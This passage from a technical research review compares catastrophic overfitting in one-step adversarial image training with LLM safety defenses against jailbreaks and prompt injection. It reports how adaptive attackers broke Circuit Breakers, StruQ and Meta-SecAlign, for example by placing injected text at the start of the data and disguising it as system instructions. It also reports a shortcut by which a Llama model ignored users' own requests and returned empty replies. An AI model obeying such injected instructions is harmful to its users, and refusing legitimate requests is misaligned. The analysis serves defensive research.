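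The collapse looks less sudden at a finer timescale. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, retrained ResNet-18 against FGSM and saved the model every few dozen batches. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches, less than one epoch. Accuracy under PGD fell only after that, with most of the drop taking about 75 batches. The training attack therefore weakened before robustness fell, as one would expect if the weakened attack causes the collapse, although timing alone can't prove it.

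Pan also moved the parameters in a straight line from a running average of recent parameters, which was still robust, to those of the collapsed network. Along this line, the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, while robustness fell by 69% to 77%. So no barrier in the training loss separated the robust model from the collapsed one, and the loss did almost nothing to steer gradient descent toward either.

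Other measurements show that the collapsed networks resemble the one-dimensional example, where the loss rises and then falls again before the end of the FGSM step. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) took a network that had collapsed in training at 8/255 and attacked it with FGSM steps of other sizes. Its accuracy was high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255, so an attacker doesn't need PGD to damage such a network and can use FGSM with a quarter of the usual step.

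In the one-dimensional example, the attack also lowered the loss. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls such cases abnormal adversarial examples and reports that a few appear before the collapse.

### Variety or a better search

Wong and colleagues guessed that a random start helps by adding variety to the attacks. Plain FGSM only produces changes at the corners of the allowed set, where every color value has changed by the full 8, so a network might learn to be safe only at the corners. They had some evidence for this, because the changes PGD found tended to be further inside the set when it attacked a collapsed network than when it attacked a robust one.

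Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this idea by training with ten-step PGD but moving each result to a corner before training the network on it. Accuracy under PGD was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training and 0.00% for FGSM. Since FGSM also trains only on corners, it failed because it searched for them poorly, not because its examples lacked variety.

They propose that a random start helps because it shortens the perturbation. Some values start on one side of the original, step toward the other and end up short of the limit. For a step size between 0 and $2\varepsilon$, the root-mean-square change per color value is

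$$\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}}$$

With $\varepsilon=8/255$ and a step of 10/255, this comes to about 7.1/255 instead of 8/255. The error of a linear approximation grows roughly with the square of the distance, so the gradient is more reliable over a shorter step. The formula also fits the failure of the doubled step, $\alpha=2\varepsilon$, where it gives exactly $\varepsilon$ because the step carries every value to the limit wherever it started.

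If length is what matters, a shorter step without any randomness should work too, and it did. When training stopped before any collapse, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 gave 45.35% accuracy under PGD, compared with 45.60% with a random start and 36.35% with the full step.

Length can't be the whole explanation, though. Tramèr and colleagues had also trained with a random step, and their digit classifier still got only 18.0% under PGD. Wong and colleagues repeated that recipe ten times at a limit of 0.3 and compared it with their own:

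| Random start | Gradient step | Accuracy under PGD, with standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Half the limit, up or down (Tramèr and colleagues) | 0.15 | 34.58% ± 36.06 |
| Half the limit, up or down | 0.30 | 26.53% ± 32.48 |
| Uniform within the limit | 0.15 | 72.92% ± 10.40 |
| Uniform within the limit (Wong and colleagues) | 0.30 | 86.21% ± 0.75 |

If the signs of the gradient are unrelated to the noise, the recipe of Tramèr and colleagues leaves half of the values unchanged and moves the rest by the full limit, so the root-mean-square change is about 71% of the limit. The recipe of Wong and colleagues gives 82%, so the longer perturbation did far better here. The standard deviation of 36 points means that the original recipe produced very different networks from one run to the next, and the 18.0% was one result from a wide range.

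The corner experiment shows that training doesn't need variety when the search is good. On digits, spreading out the starting points clearly helped a weak search, perhaps because a less predictable attack is harder for the network to adapt to. An ablation by Teymourian and colleagues on PathMNIST, a set of medical images, mostly supports choosing the step better, although they argue that variety is important. Their method adapts the step size to the curvature of the loss and then draws the steps at random up to that size. Removing the adaptive step size lowered accuracy under PGD from 45.56% to 17.23%, while removing the random draw lowered it only to 45.35%.

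### Larger perturbations and other datasets

The random start helps only over a narrow range of perturbation sizes. On CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that plain FGSM training works up to $\varepsilon = 6/255$, and that a random start with a step of $1.25\varepsilon$ extends this to 9/255. At 10/255, accuracy under PGD is 0% even with the random start.

Slightly more expensive methods collapse too. "Free" adversarial training uses each backward pass twice, to update both the parameters and the perturbation, and repeats every batch several times so that the perturbation can build up. Two-step PGD costs one more gradient per update than FGSM. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained five networks with each method, without early stopping:

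| Training method | Accuracy under PGD, limit 8/255 | Accuracy under PGD, limit 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with random start | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| "Free" training | 45.90% | 0.00% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 48.43% | 9.92% ± 14.00 |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% |
| PGD, 2 steps, with GradAlign | 47.76% | 29.80% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 50.04% | 33.24% |

At 8/255, every method except plain FGSM looks acceptable, and a trainer could reasonably conclude that PGD's extra steps add only a few points. At 16/255, random-start FGSM and "free" training are useless, and plain two-step PGD is not much better. The standard deviation for two-step PGD shows that its five runs did not all end with similar results.

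Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss proportional to one minus the gradient alignment. This keeps the loss straight enough for a single gradient to be useful. Networks trained with FGSM and GradAlign did not collapse even at 32/255, although they classified only 23% of clean images correctly at that size. At 16/255, FGSM training was useless without GradAlign but reached 28.88% robust accuracy with it, even though the attack was no stronger. GradAlign also improved two-step PGD by about 20 points at 16/255, but it did not help at 8/255, where two-step PGD doesn't collapse.

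The safe range also changes with the data. On photographs of house numbers, random-start FGSM already failed at 8/255, with 0.00% accuracy under PGD, while two-step PGD gave 47.28%. On ImageNet, plain FGSM training did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255, and at 6/255 it still gave 20.6% accuracy under PGD. But adding a random start, which had prevented collapse on CIFAR-10, led to a collapse at 6/255, with 0.1% accuracy under PGD. Andriushchenko and Flammarion were unable to repeat the ImageNet runs with different random seeds, so the collapse may have been bad luck, but it shows that a random start does not always prevent collapse.

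### Fast training in 2026

Researchers have since proposed many more ways to make one-step training reliable. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, reimplemented over twenty methods and trained them all on the same architectures with the same settings. They tested the results with AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks that needs no tuning. On CIFAR-10, these are some of the scores and training times:

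| Training method | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28% | 33 minutes |
| FGSM with random start | 43.09% ± 5.33 | 32 minutes |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.99% | 94 minutes |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 49 minutes |
| PGD | 44.33% | 116 minutes |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% | 117 minutes |

NuAT is a one-step method that also penalizes differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked pictures. It nearly matches the best PGD score in well under half the time. Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed one-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. These methods compare most favorably with plain PGD, which scores 44.33%. But the fast methods also use weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the parameters, so PGD with weight averaging is the fairer comparison, and NuAT scores slightly below it.

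The benchmark's procedure also hides collapses, because for every run it keeps the version of the network that did best against ten-step PGD on held-out images. Plain FGSM gets 37.28% because the procedure picks a network from before the collapse. The procedure can still select a weak network. The ELLE method averaged 50.74% under ten-step PGD but only 32.46% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25 points across three runs, so at least one of its networks must have been much weaker than its ten-step PGD result suggested.

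Collapse is still a problem for the strongest fast methods. Pan built one by combining two kinds of penalty on the difference between clean and attacked outputs, and half of its CIFAR-10 runs collapsed. Pan then added a guard that resets the parameters to their running average whenever accuracy under ten-step PGD drops too far. None of the guarded runs ended in collapse, and their accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45%, about the same as PGD training with weight averaging. The method still trains on a one-step attack, but it now relies on a stronger attack to detect collapse.

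Fast methods that succeed on the usual datasets can fail on others. Teymourian and colleagues trained models with several of them on PathMNIST at 8/255. N-FGSM and AAER, which both do well on CIFAR-10, reached only about 1.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, while SORA reached 35.54%. The same team designed SORA, and competing methods often do worse in such tests than when their own designers run them. However, the team did search for better settings for the older methods and found none that worked on PathMNIST without a large loss elsewhere.

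### The condition for a cheap attack to suffice

For the parameters $\theta_t$ that training has reached at some point, the worst-case loss on a picture splits into two parts:

$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(\theta_t,x+\delta,y)\;=\;L(\theta_t,x+\delta_{\text{cheap}},y)\;+\;G_t$$

The first part is the loss under the training attack, and $G_t$ is the additional loss that this attack misses. Training minimizes only the first part. A one-step attack is good enough as long as $G_t$ stays small, because a low training loss then means a low worst-case loss. The true worst-case loss is unknown, so in practice the loss under the one-step attack has to stay close to the loss under a strong attack, such as PGD with many steps and restarts.

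Before Andriushchenko and Flammarion's network collapsed, FGSM achieved at least 95% of PGD's average loss, and the network was moderately robust. On Inception v3, the one-step attack reached only 19% of the multi-step loss even before adversarial training, so the failure there is unsurprising. But the two networks differ in too many ways to compare precisely, including a perturbation limit twice as large for Inception v3.

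Whether an attack is good enough depends on both the attack and the current model. FGSM was adequate against ResNet-18 in epoch 20 and useless in epoch 24, although the attack's code had not changed. Testing a single-step attack once at the start of training is therefore poor evidence of how the run will end, and the test has to be repeated for as long as the model keeps changing.

No one can yet reliably predict whether the condition will hold. It depends on the perturbation limit, the dataset and the details of training, and sometimes on the random seed. Half of Pan's unguarded runs collapsed, for example, depending on the seed. Trainers can watch for signs of collapse with little extra computation. Teymourian and colleagues compare the gradient that the attack uses with the gradient at the attacked image, which the program already computes to update the parameters. In their CIFAR-10 run,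 the similarity between the two began to fall about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged.

Enforcing the condition can use up much of the time that one-step training saves. GradAlign makes FGSM training about three times slower. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, it took 80% as long as PGD training and gave a less robust network than PGD with weight averaging. A shorter step adds no computation, but it trains the network on smaller perturbations than the threat model allows. NuAT and Pan's guarded method show that one-step training can do better than this on CIFAR-10.

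## The argument from image classifiers to language models

Nasr and colleagues argue that safety training of language models repeats the mistake of one-step adversarial training. Their adaptive attacks broke three defenses that train a language model on examples of attacks: Circuit Breakers, which targets jailbreaks, and StruQ and MetaSecAlign, which target prompt injections. They compare this with image classifiers, where training against "a fixed set of pre-computed or weak perturbations" also failed to generalize. They add that only training against attacks optimized inside the training loop has made image classifiers meaningfully robust, and only within the space of attacks that the optimization covered.

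The comparison takes up one paragraph of their paper. Written out as premises, it looks like this:

1. A model trained against a one-step attack can reach a low training loss without becoming robust.
2. This happens because the training attack is a poor stand-in for the worst inputs in the threat model.
3. Safety training of language models also uses attacks that are poor stand-ins for the threat.
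4. Therefore, safety training can also produce a model that withstands its training attack and little else.

The evidence for premise 1 is strong, but it shows only that the failure can happen. Wong and colleagues, whom Nasr and colleagues cite as one of their sources, mainly found that one-step training with a random start works fairly well at 8/255. The conclusion is no stronger than the premise, so it doesn't tell us how often safety training fails.

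Premise 3 also has good support. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that many adversarial training methods for language models are built around a single attack setting, and that researchers rarely test whether the robustness carries over to other attacks, models or tasks. Nasr and colleagues write that the available attack collections are very small, and that real attackers will always find attacks outside them.

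Premise 2 is the difficult one. Several things can make an attack a poor stand-in, and the image research examined one of them far more closely than the others.

### Three meanings of "weak"

Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of inputs that a training attack is able to produce, which is some part of the threat model $\mathcal{S}$. The loss that the attack misses, $G_t$, then has two parts:

$$G_t=\Big(\max_{\mathcal{S}}L-\max_{\mathcal{A}}L\Big)+\Big(\max_{\mathcal{A}}L-L_{\text{attack}}\Big)$$

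All losses are measured on the current model, and neither part can be negative. The first part is large when the attack's set of inputs is too narrow, and the second is large when the attack searches that set poorly. If the attack is fixed, the second part can also grow during training, because the inputs that were worst for an earlier model may be harmless to the current one.

A model trained on a fixed attack can learn to recognize that attack's features. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 jailbreaks that each use one of 20 ways to disguise a harmful request. A model that recognizes the 20 disguises gets a perfect training score, but a 21st disguise may still work. Kurakin and colleagues found a similar problem, label leaking, with FGSM, an in-loop attack. Recomputing an attack therefore doesn't prevent the problem if the new examples look much like the old ones.

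If the attack used during training searches poorly, the model can learn the degenerate solution of disrupting the search. A language model could plausibly do this. An automated attacker may try variants of a prompt, keep whichever one scores slightly better and build on it. If training makes the model refuse all the nearby variants equally firmly, their scores no longer differ and the attacker can't tell which one to build on, even though a very different prompt might work.

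If the search is good but the set of perturbations is too narrow, the model may not be robust to perturbations outside that set. Tramèr and colleagues showed this on a digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained against PGD. They rotated each digit by 20 degrees before running a multi-step attack, and accuracy fell to 65%, although the rotation alone caused errors on fewer than 5% of the digits. When they also flipped five random pixels per image, accuracy fell below 50%.

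They also found a trick that gives robustness only inside the pixel limit. In an average picture of a digit, over 80% of the pixels are pure black or pure white, and only 6% have values between 0.2 and 0.8. Rounding every pixel to black or white therefore undoes most changes of up to 0.3. An ordinary classifier with this rounding step and no adversarial training had an error rate of at most 11.4% under a white-box multi-step attack. On the rotated digits, it did as badly as the PGD-trained classifier.

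For a language model, the set of attack prompts might be all those that consist of a harmful request and a short added string. Training against every such string would not necessarily protect the model from an attacker who spreads the request over a long conversation. A developer who claimed only that the model resists added strings would still be correct, but a chatbot's users are not limited to that kind of attack.

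### Fixed or in-loop, weak or strong

The attacks discussed so far differ in whether the program recomputes them during training and in how well they search:

| | Weak search | Strong search |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed** | One-step images transferred from other networks; lists of old jailbreaks | The best transferred images; jailbreaks that experts have just found on the current model |
| **In-loop** | FGSM; automated attackers with small budgets | PGD; automated attackers with large budgets, at best |

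Attacks can move between the table's columns as the model changes, as FGSM did when Andriushchenko and Flammarion's network collapsed. Similarly, a list of new jailbreaks is strong at first but becomes weak as the model learns to refuse them. The table also doesn't show how wide a set each attack searches, and any of these attacks can search one that is too narrow.

Automated attackers with large budgets count only tentatively as strong. Nasr and colleagues describe their own automated attacks as less reliable than PGD is on images. On a selection of defenses and scenarios, their search-based attack succeeded 69% of the time, while participants in their red-teaming competition collectively succeeded every time. Image researchers fixed one-step training by replacing FGSM with PGD, but in 2025 language-model developers had no equally dependable attack to switch to.

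### The objection that FGSM is not a fixed attack

The argument takes evidence about in-loop attacks and applies it to fixed ones. Goodfellow, Tramèr and Wong and their colleagues, whom Nasr and colleagues cite, all studied training that recomputes FGSM or a close variant at every update. The degenerate solution depends on this, because it requires the parameters $\theta$ to appear inside the attack. With a fixed perturbation $\bar\delta_k$ for each picture, the training objective is

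$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}L(\theta,\,x_k+\bar\delta_k,\,y_k)$$

and $\theta$ appears only in the loss. The model can't make these perturbations any weaker, so it can lower the loss only by classifying the attacked pictures better. In the same way, a jailbreak on a list stays exactly as it is, whatever the language model learns.

To remedy the degenerate solution, Tramèr and colleagues recommend attacks that the model can't influence. So one of the papers that Nasr and colleagues cite against fixed attacks is partly an argument for them.

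This objection refutes one version of the argument, because a language model can't interfere with the search that produced a fixed list of attacks. But training on such a list could still fail, since the model could learn to recognize features of the familiar attacks or become robust only to a narrow set. Ensemble adversarial training, the remedy that Tramèr and colleagues proposed, offers a way to check this on images.

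### Ensemble adversarial training

For each batch of images, the program randomly chooses either the network in training or one of several frozen networks. It computes one-step adversarial images on the chosen network and replaces half of the batch with them. The frozen networks' gradients never change, so trainers can compute them once for the whole training set. The average batch therefore takes less computation than in ordinary adversarial training.

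Because attacks often transfer between networks, Tramèr and colleagues expected the frozen networks to supply reasonably good approximations of the inner maximum. They also give a theorem. Informally, if a network withstands the frozen attacks it trained on, its error is bounded under any future black-box attack that is not "much stronger" on average. The formal version, which for simplicity covers training on the frozen attacks alone, implies that with probability at least $1-\beta$

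$$R(h,\mathcal{A}^*)\;\le\;\hat R(h,\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}})+\operatorname{disc}(\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}},\mathcal{A}^*)+2R_N(\mathcal{H})+O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{N}}\right)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}$ and $\mathcal{A}^*$ stand for the pictures produced by the training attacks and by the future attack. $R$ is the average loss of the network $h$ under the future attack, and $\hat R$ is its average loss on the $N$ training pictures. The last two terms depend on how flexible the family of models is and shrink as $N$ grows. The discrepancy, $\operatorname{disc}$, measures how differently the two kinds of attack can affect the same pair of models. It is small if models that do well against the training attacks also tend to do well against the future one.

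The bound doesn't require a pixel limit, so similar reasoning could apply to a collection of jailbreaks. But the discrepancy depends on an attack nobody has seen yet. Nasr and colleagues claim that real attacks will inevitably fall outside the training collection, which would mean the discrepancy will be large. The bound also doesn't cover white-box attackers, who choose their images after looking at the trained network.

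On ImageNet, Tramèr and colleagues tested each network with 20 transfer attacks that they computed on networks not used in training. The table shows error rates, with the highest of the 20 for transfer attacks, and the ratio of one-step to multi-step loss:

| Network | No attack | Its own one-step attack | Worst transfer attack | One-step loss / multi-step loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% | 19% |
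| Inception v3, one-step training | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% | 7% |
| Inception v3, ensemble with 2 frozen networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% | 13% |
| Inception v3, ensemble with 3 frozen networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% | 18% |
| Inception ResNet v2, one-step training | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% | 8% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble with 2 frozen networks | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% | 14% |

Adding frozen networks reduced the worst transfer error of Inception v3 from 40.8% to about 34%. The one-step attack also regained much of its strength, and with three frozen networks it was almost as strong as on the ordinary Inception v3. This supports the objection, because the model interfered less with the attack's search when it had less influence over the attacks used in training. However, the training attacks were not all fixed, since a third or a quarter of the batches still used attacks on the network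 being trained.

The networks had less gradient masking but remained weak against white-box attacks. Their error rates under multi-step and random-step attacks were similar to those of the network with one-step training. Tramèr and colleagues had aimed only for robustness to black-box attacks, which they considered a more realistic goal for deployed systems.

### The 2017 competition

At first, ensemble adversarial training did very well against attackers without access to the network. In a 2017 competition held by the NIPS machine-learning conference, the organizers ran teams' attacks and defenses against each other. Tramèr and colleagues' Inception ResNet v2 came first among 70 defenses in the first round, averaging 95.3% accuracy under attack. The second-best defense scored 89.9%.

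The team then released the network, so anyone could compute attacks on it. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) describes the method that won both attack tracks. For small perturbations, its targeted version gave two-thirds of the weight to the released network and one-third to an ordinary Inception v3. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), the official report, ranks the best of the organizers' baseline defenses, apparently the released network, 56th of 107 in the final round. The low rank partly reflects better competitors, and most of the top defenses were built on that network.

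*Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) describes the winning defense, which was trained on a fixed set of 14 kinds of attack. It used denoisers, which remove the effect of an attack before the classifier gives its answer, on four networks, two of them from ensemble adversarial training. Its accuracy averaged 95.3%, but Tramèr and colleagues report that it fell to 11.8% against some attacks. Another team randomly perturbed the pictures before passing them to the released network, and kept at least 53.6% accuracy against every submitted attack. An attacker would choose the attack that works best, so by that standard the winning defense was much worse than its average suggests.

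### Later transfer attacks

Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, asked whether the released networks were safe from transfer attacks. They noticed that defended networks rely on different parts of a picture than ordinary networks, so a perturbation that closely fits the gradient of one ordinary network tends to fail on defended ones. To make the perturbation less specific to one network, they optimized it to work on many slightly shifted copies of the picture. They approximated this by blurring the gradient before each step, which needs hardly any extra computation.

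Their strongest attack, TI-DIM, combined the blurring with random resizing of the picture and with momentum, which carries over part of the gradient from earlier steps. They computed it on four ordinary networks without using the defended ones. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Against Defenses via Multi-Scale Transformation* (2025) later attacked the same three defended networks with a newer method, SGP-STDM, computed on two ordinary networks. These are the error rates:

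| Transfer attack | Inception v3, 2 frozen networks | Inception v3, 3 frozen networks | Inception ResNet v2, 2 frozen networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 27.5% | 23.7% | 13.4% |
| Multi-step with momentum | 50.5% | 48.3% | 32.8% |
| TI-DIM (2019) | 84.8% | 82.7% | 78.0% |
| SGP-STDM (2025) | 89.5% | 90.0% | 82.5% |

The 34% that Tramèr and colleagues reported was measured on different images, so FGSM is the better baseline here. The error rate on Inception ResNet v2 rose from 13.4% under FGSM to 78.0% under TI-DIM. TI-DIM improved only the search, since the pixel limit and the attacker's access were the same for both attacks.

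A better attack could fool a defended network even when the attacker used the same type of source network as in training. The first defended network in the table had trained on one-step images from an Inception v3 and another frozen network. When Dong and colleagues computed attacks on an Inception v3 alone, FGSM fooled the defended network 15.6% of the time, and the better attack, TI-DIM, fooled it 46.9% of the time.

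These results answer the objection. The defended networks could not influence the attacks from frozen networks, yet they became robust mainly to attacks like those. The theorem remains true, but its guarantee did not cover TI-DIM, which was "much stronger" than the training attacks. However, the training attacks were both fixed and one-step, so the results don't show how much each property contributed to the failure. A fixed set that included images from stronger transfer attacks might have worked better.

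In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) computed transfer attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50 and tested them on a network from Wong and colleagues' random-start FGSM training. The network's error rate was 39.7% under a plain multi-step attack and 49.7% under GRA, a much stronger attack. For an ordinary Inception v3, switching to GRA raised the error rate from 17.7% to 81.9%. The stronger attack therefore made far less difference to the one-step network, perhaps because its training attack was in-loop and had not collapsed. But that network did poorly even under the weaker attack, and the two networks differ in too many other ways for the comparison to be conclusive.

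### What evidence from language models can test

An adaptive attack that breaks a language model's defense shows that the defense isn't robust, but not why. The failures that Nasr and colleagues found are consistent with all three explanations: the model learned to recognize familiar features of the training attacks, training spoiled the search for attacks, or the training attacks covered too narrow a set. To tell these apart, researchers need to know how the developers trained the model and choose the test attacks accordingly.

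Models trained on a fixed collection of attacks can be used to test whether safety training teaches a model the features of familiar attacks. The most informative tests use attacks that differ from the collection by varying amounts. A model that fails on a reworded attack from its collection has learned less than one that fails only on an entirely new kind of attack. These models can't be used to test for the degenerate solution, in which a model learns to make the search for attacks fail, because their training doesn't include a search.

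To test for a degenerate solution, researchers would need a model trained against an in-loop attacker. They would have to run that attacker on the model before and after training and compare its success each time with that of a much stronger attacker, as Tramèr and colleagues did for the one-step attack. They could also try the in-loop attacker's prompts on other models. If training has degraded the attacker, its prompts from late in training should work less well on those models than its early ones.

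To show that the set was too narrow, researchers would need a model that withstands strong attacks of the kind used in training but fails against a kind that the training attacker could not have produced. Cases in which training on an attack that takes little compute gives wider robustness are just as relevant, because they would show that such an attack isn't necessarily a poor stand-in. Premise 3 would then need more support than the fact that developers use attacks that take little compute.

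## Language models trained on fixed collections of attacks

A model trained on a fixed collection of attacks may learn only the features that those attacks share, or become robust only to inputs that resemble them. The three trained defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke have less in common with one-step training, and with each other, than the comparison suggests, though they are still the obvious place to look for both failures.

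### What the three defenses trained on

Nasr and colleagues write that all three defenses generate their training attacks with a mixture of hand-written rules and optimization. The defenses' original papers describe simpler procedures, and one of the three doesn't train against particular attacks.

Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) developed StruQ, a defense against prompt injection. They used reserved tokens to separate a developer's instruction from outside data, such as an email, and fine-tuned models to follow only the instruction. At least half of the training examples contained no attack. In up to a quarter, they added an unrelated instruction from another training example to the end of the data. In the rest, the added text also imitated a finished reply, so that the unrelated instruction looked like the next task. They didn't optimize any of these attacks, and they contrast their method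 with gradient-based adversarial training.

Meta-SecAlign also trains on unrelated instructions planted in the data, but it compares two replies. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, minimize

$$\log\Big(1+e^{-\beta\,[\,r(y_{\text{user}})-r(y_{\text{planted}})\,]}\Big),\qquad r(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The input with the planted instruction is $x$, $y_{\text{user}}$ is a reply to the user's instruction, and $y_{\text{planted}}$ is a reply to the planted one. The model in training gives a reply the probability $\pi_\theta$, and the original model gives it $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The quantity $r$ measures how far training has raised that reply's probability, and the constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the difference counts. Training makes the reply to the user more likely relative to the reply to the planted instruction. The attacked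 input $x$ doesn't depend on $\theta$, so the model trains on a fixed attack. *SecAlign* (2024), which introduced the underlying method, mentions optimizing the injections at every fine-tuning step only as a possible extension.

Circuit Breakers is the odd one out. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, present it as an alternative to adversarial training, which they criticize for countering specific attacks and failing on new ones. They collect text that evokes harmful behavior in the model, often harmful replies without the requests that led to them. For this text, they train the model's internal representations to point in a different direction from the original model's, by minimizing

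$$\max\big(0,\;\cos(\text{rep}_{\text{orig}},\,\text{rep}_{\theta})\big)$$

A second loss keeps the representations of harmless conversations close to the original ones. The reasoning behind the method is that many different prompts can lead to the same harmful reply, so the defender should cover the replies rather than the prompts. The team used static jailbreaks from HarmBench only to choose the method's settings.

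Circuit Breakers trains on a fixed collection of harmful outputs rather than attacks, so if it fails, the reason can't be that the model learned to recognize specific jailbreaks during training. The collection can still be too narrow. When Zou and colleagues trained separate models on single categories of harm, each model was most robust in its own category, and training on a broad category such as illegal activities generalized to other categories better than training on cybercrime did.

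### What the adaptive attacks found

Nasr and colleagues used two automated attackers against these defenses. In the first, a language model without safety training proposed an attack, received the target's reply and a score, and tried again, five times per session. It ran 32 sessions for each test case while reinforcement learning updated its parameters. It also received the methods section of the paper describing the defense. The second attacker kept a pool of candidate attacks and used a language model to improve promising ones, based on feedback from the target.

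| Defense | Result on earlier tests | Adaptive attacker | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ | at most 2% for hand-written attacks | reinforcement learning | every case tested |
| Meta-SecAlign | 2% on AgentDojo's static attacks | search | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | 3.8% on average over ten tests | reinforcement learning | 100% |

An attack on StruQ succeeded if it made the model print a fixed phrase. AgentDojo tests agents that come across planted instructions while using tools such as a calendar or a messaging service, and the adaptive attack ran on 80 of its cases. The Circuit Breakers result is for HarmBench, and the earlier average is for an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

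The 2% that preceded the rise to 96% was weak evidence of a strong defense, because the static attacks in AgentDojo usually fail even without one. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues found that they succeeded only 14.7% of the time against the undefended model.

The adaptive attackers also had many more tries. The first attacker got 160 tries at each case, in 32 sessions of five. This is a fair test of security, because real attackers can keep trying too, but it means the rates before and after don't measure the same thing. Nasr and colleagues say they wanted to know whether each defense works, not how much effort it takes to break, so their results can't rule out that training made the attacks take more effort.

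Automated scoring could also have inflated the results. Against StruQ, the attacker at one point learned to raise its score by repeating a string many times, which worked because language models tend to echo repeated text. The team noticed this and manually checked every attack they counted.

Even with these caveats, all three defenses failed almost completely. The caveats do make it less clear why they failed. Circuit Breakers didn't use a fixed set of attacks in training and failed as badly as the two defenses that did, so the shared failure is poor evidence that fixed attack sets in particular were the cause. A determined attacker may have been able to break almost any defense of that period, whatever it was trained on.

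Schwinn and Geisler (2024) had already raised a different doubt about Circuit Breakers. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, they tested it with attacks that change the vectors representing the input tokens, without any limit on the change. The original paper had reported high robustness to such attacks, even though they give an attacker more freedom than typing a prompt does. Schwinn and Geisler concluded that this robustness may be overestimated. They also cite earlier research on robustness as a reason for doubt, though they concede that its findings may not carry over directly to attacks on language models.

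### How StruQ fared as attacks moved away from its training set

StruQ's own tests are more informative about the cause, because they range from attacks close to the training examples to attacks fitted to each case. Chen, Piet and colleagues fine-tuned two models and measured these success rates:

| Attack | Llama, undefended | Llama, StruQ | Mistral, undefended | Mistral, StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
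| Hand-written, most successful type | 96% | 1% | 96% | 2% |
| Taken from a public hacking competition | 52% | 0% | 38% | 0% |
| Tree search by a language model | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
| GCG, using gradients | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |

Models trained with StruQ learned more than a list of phrases. The tests used planted instructions and imitation markers that didn't occur in training, and several attack types were new. Planted instructions in Chinese and Spanish also stopped working, although the rest of the text was in English.

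The optimized attacks did much better. Chen, Piet and colleagues attribute this to the search adapting its text to what the developer asked for, whereas hand-written attacks use the same text for every task. In 68% of the tree-search attacks on the StruQ models, the planted instruction was closely related in meaning to the original one. The instructions planted in training all came from other, randomly chosen examples, so they were usually unrelated to the original instruction. The models may have learned in part to ignore instructions that don't fit the task.

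That explanation is plausible but unproven. Tree search and GCG also use far more computation on each attack, so they could have succeeded through better search alone. The later attack by Nasr and colleagues introduced another difference by placing its text at the beginning of the data, whereas training had always placed it at the end. Most of their successful attacks were disguised as instructions from the system.

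### A shortcut based on position

A model can learn to use an instruction's position as a cue to ignore it. The original SecAlign, like StruQ, always put the planted instruction at the end of the data. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues found that a Llama model with 70 billion parameters trained this way learned to ignore any instruction at the end of the last message, whatever its source. When the user's own request was there, as it often is in an agent, the model ignored it and returned an empty reply.

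They repaired this by placing about half of the planted instructions at the beginning of the data. The table compares the two versions, which otherwise had the same training:

| | Undefended | Always at the end | Beginning or end |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | 59.8% | 15.5% | 84.5% |
| Attack success, AgentDojo | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Attack success, InjecAgent | 53.8% | 0% | 0.5% |
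| Attack success, SEP | 99.7% | 4.0% | 4.0% |

InjecAgent and SEP are two other prompt-injection benchmarks. On attack success alone, the version with the shortcut looks as good as the repaired one or slightly better. On AgentDojo, this is partly because an agent that does nothing can't carry out an attacker's instruction either. The team found the shortcut only because it also measured how many ordinary tasks the model could complete.

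This resembles label leaking, in which the classifier inferred the correct label from FGSM's perturbation. Here, the language model used the position of the planted text to identify which instruction to ignore. Both models did well on the training attack without solving the problem it was supposed to pose.

A classifier that reads labels from perturbations gains nothing on clean pictures, but it isn't necessarily worse on them. The language model, however, applied its rule to legitimate requests and became much less useful. Computing the attack without the true label ends label leaking, whereas varying the position of the planted instructions removes only one regularity. The instructions still stood at one end of the data or the other and came from unrelated tasks. The adaptive search still broke Meta-SecAlign, which includes this repair.

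### Requests in the past tense

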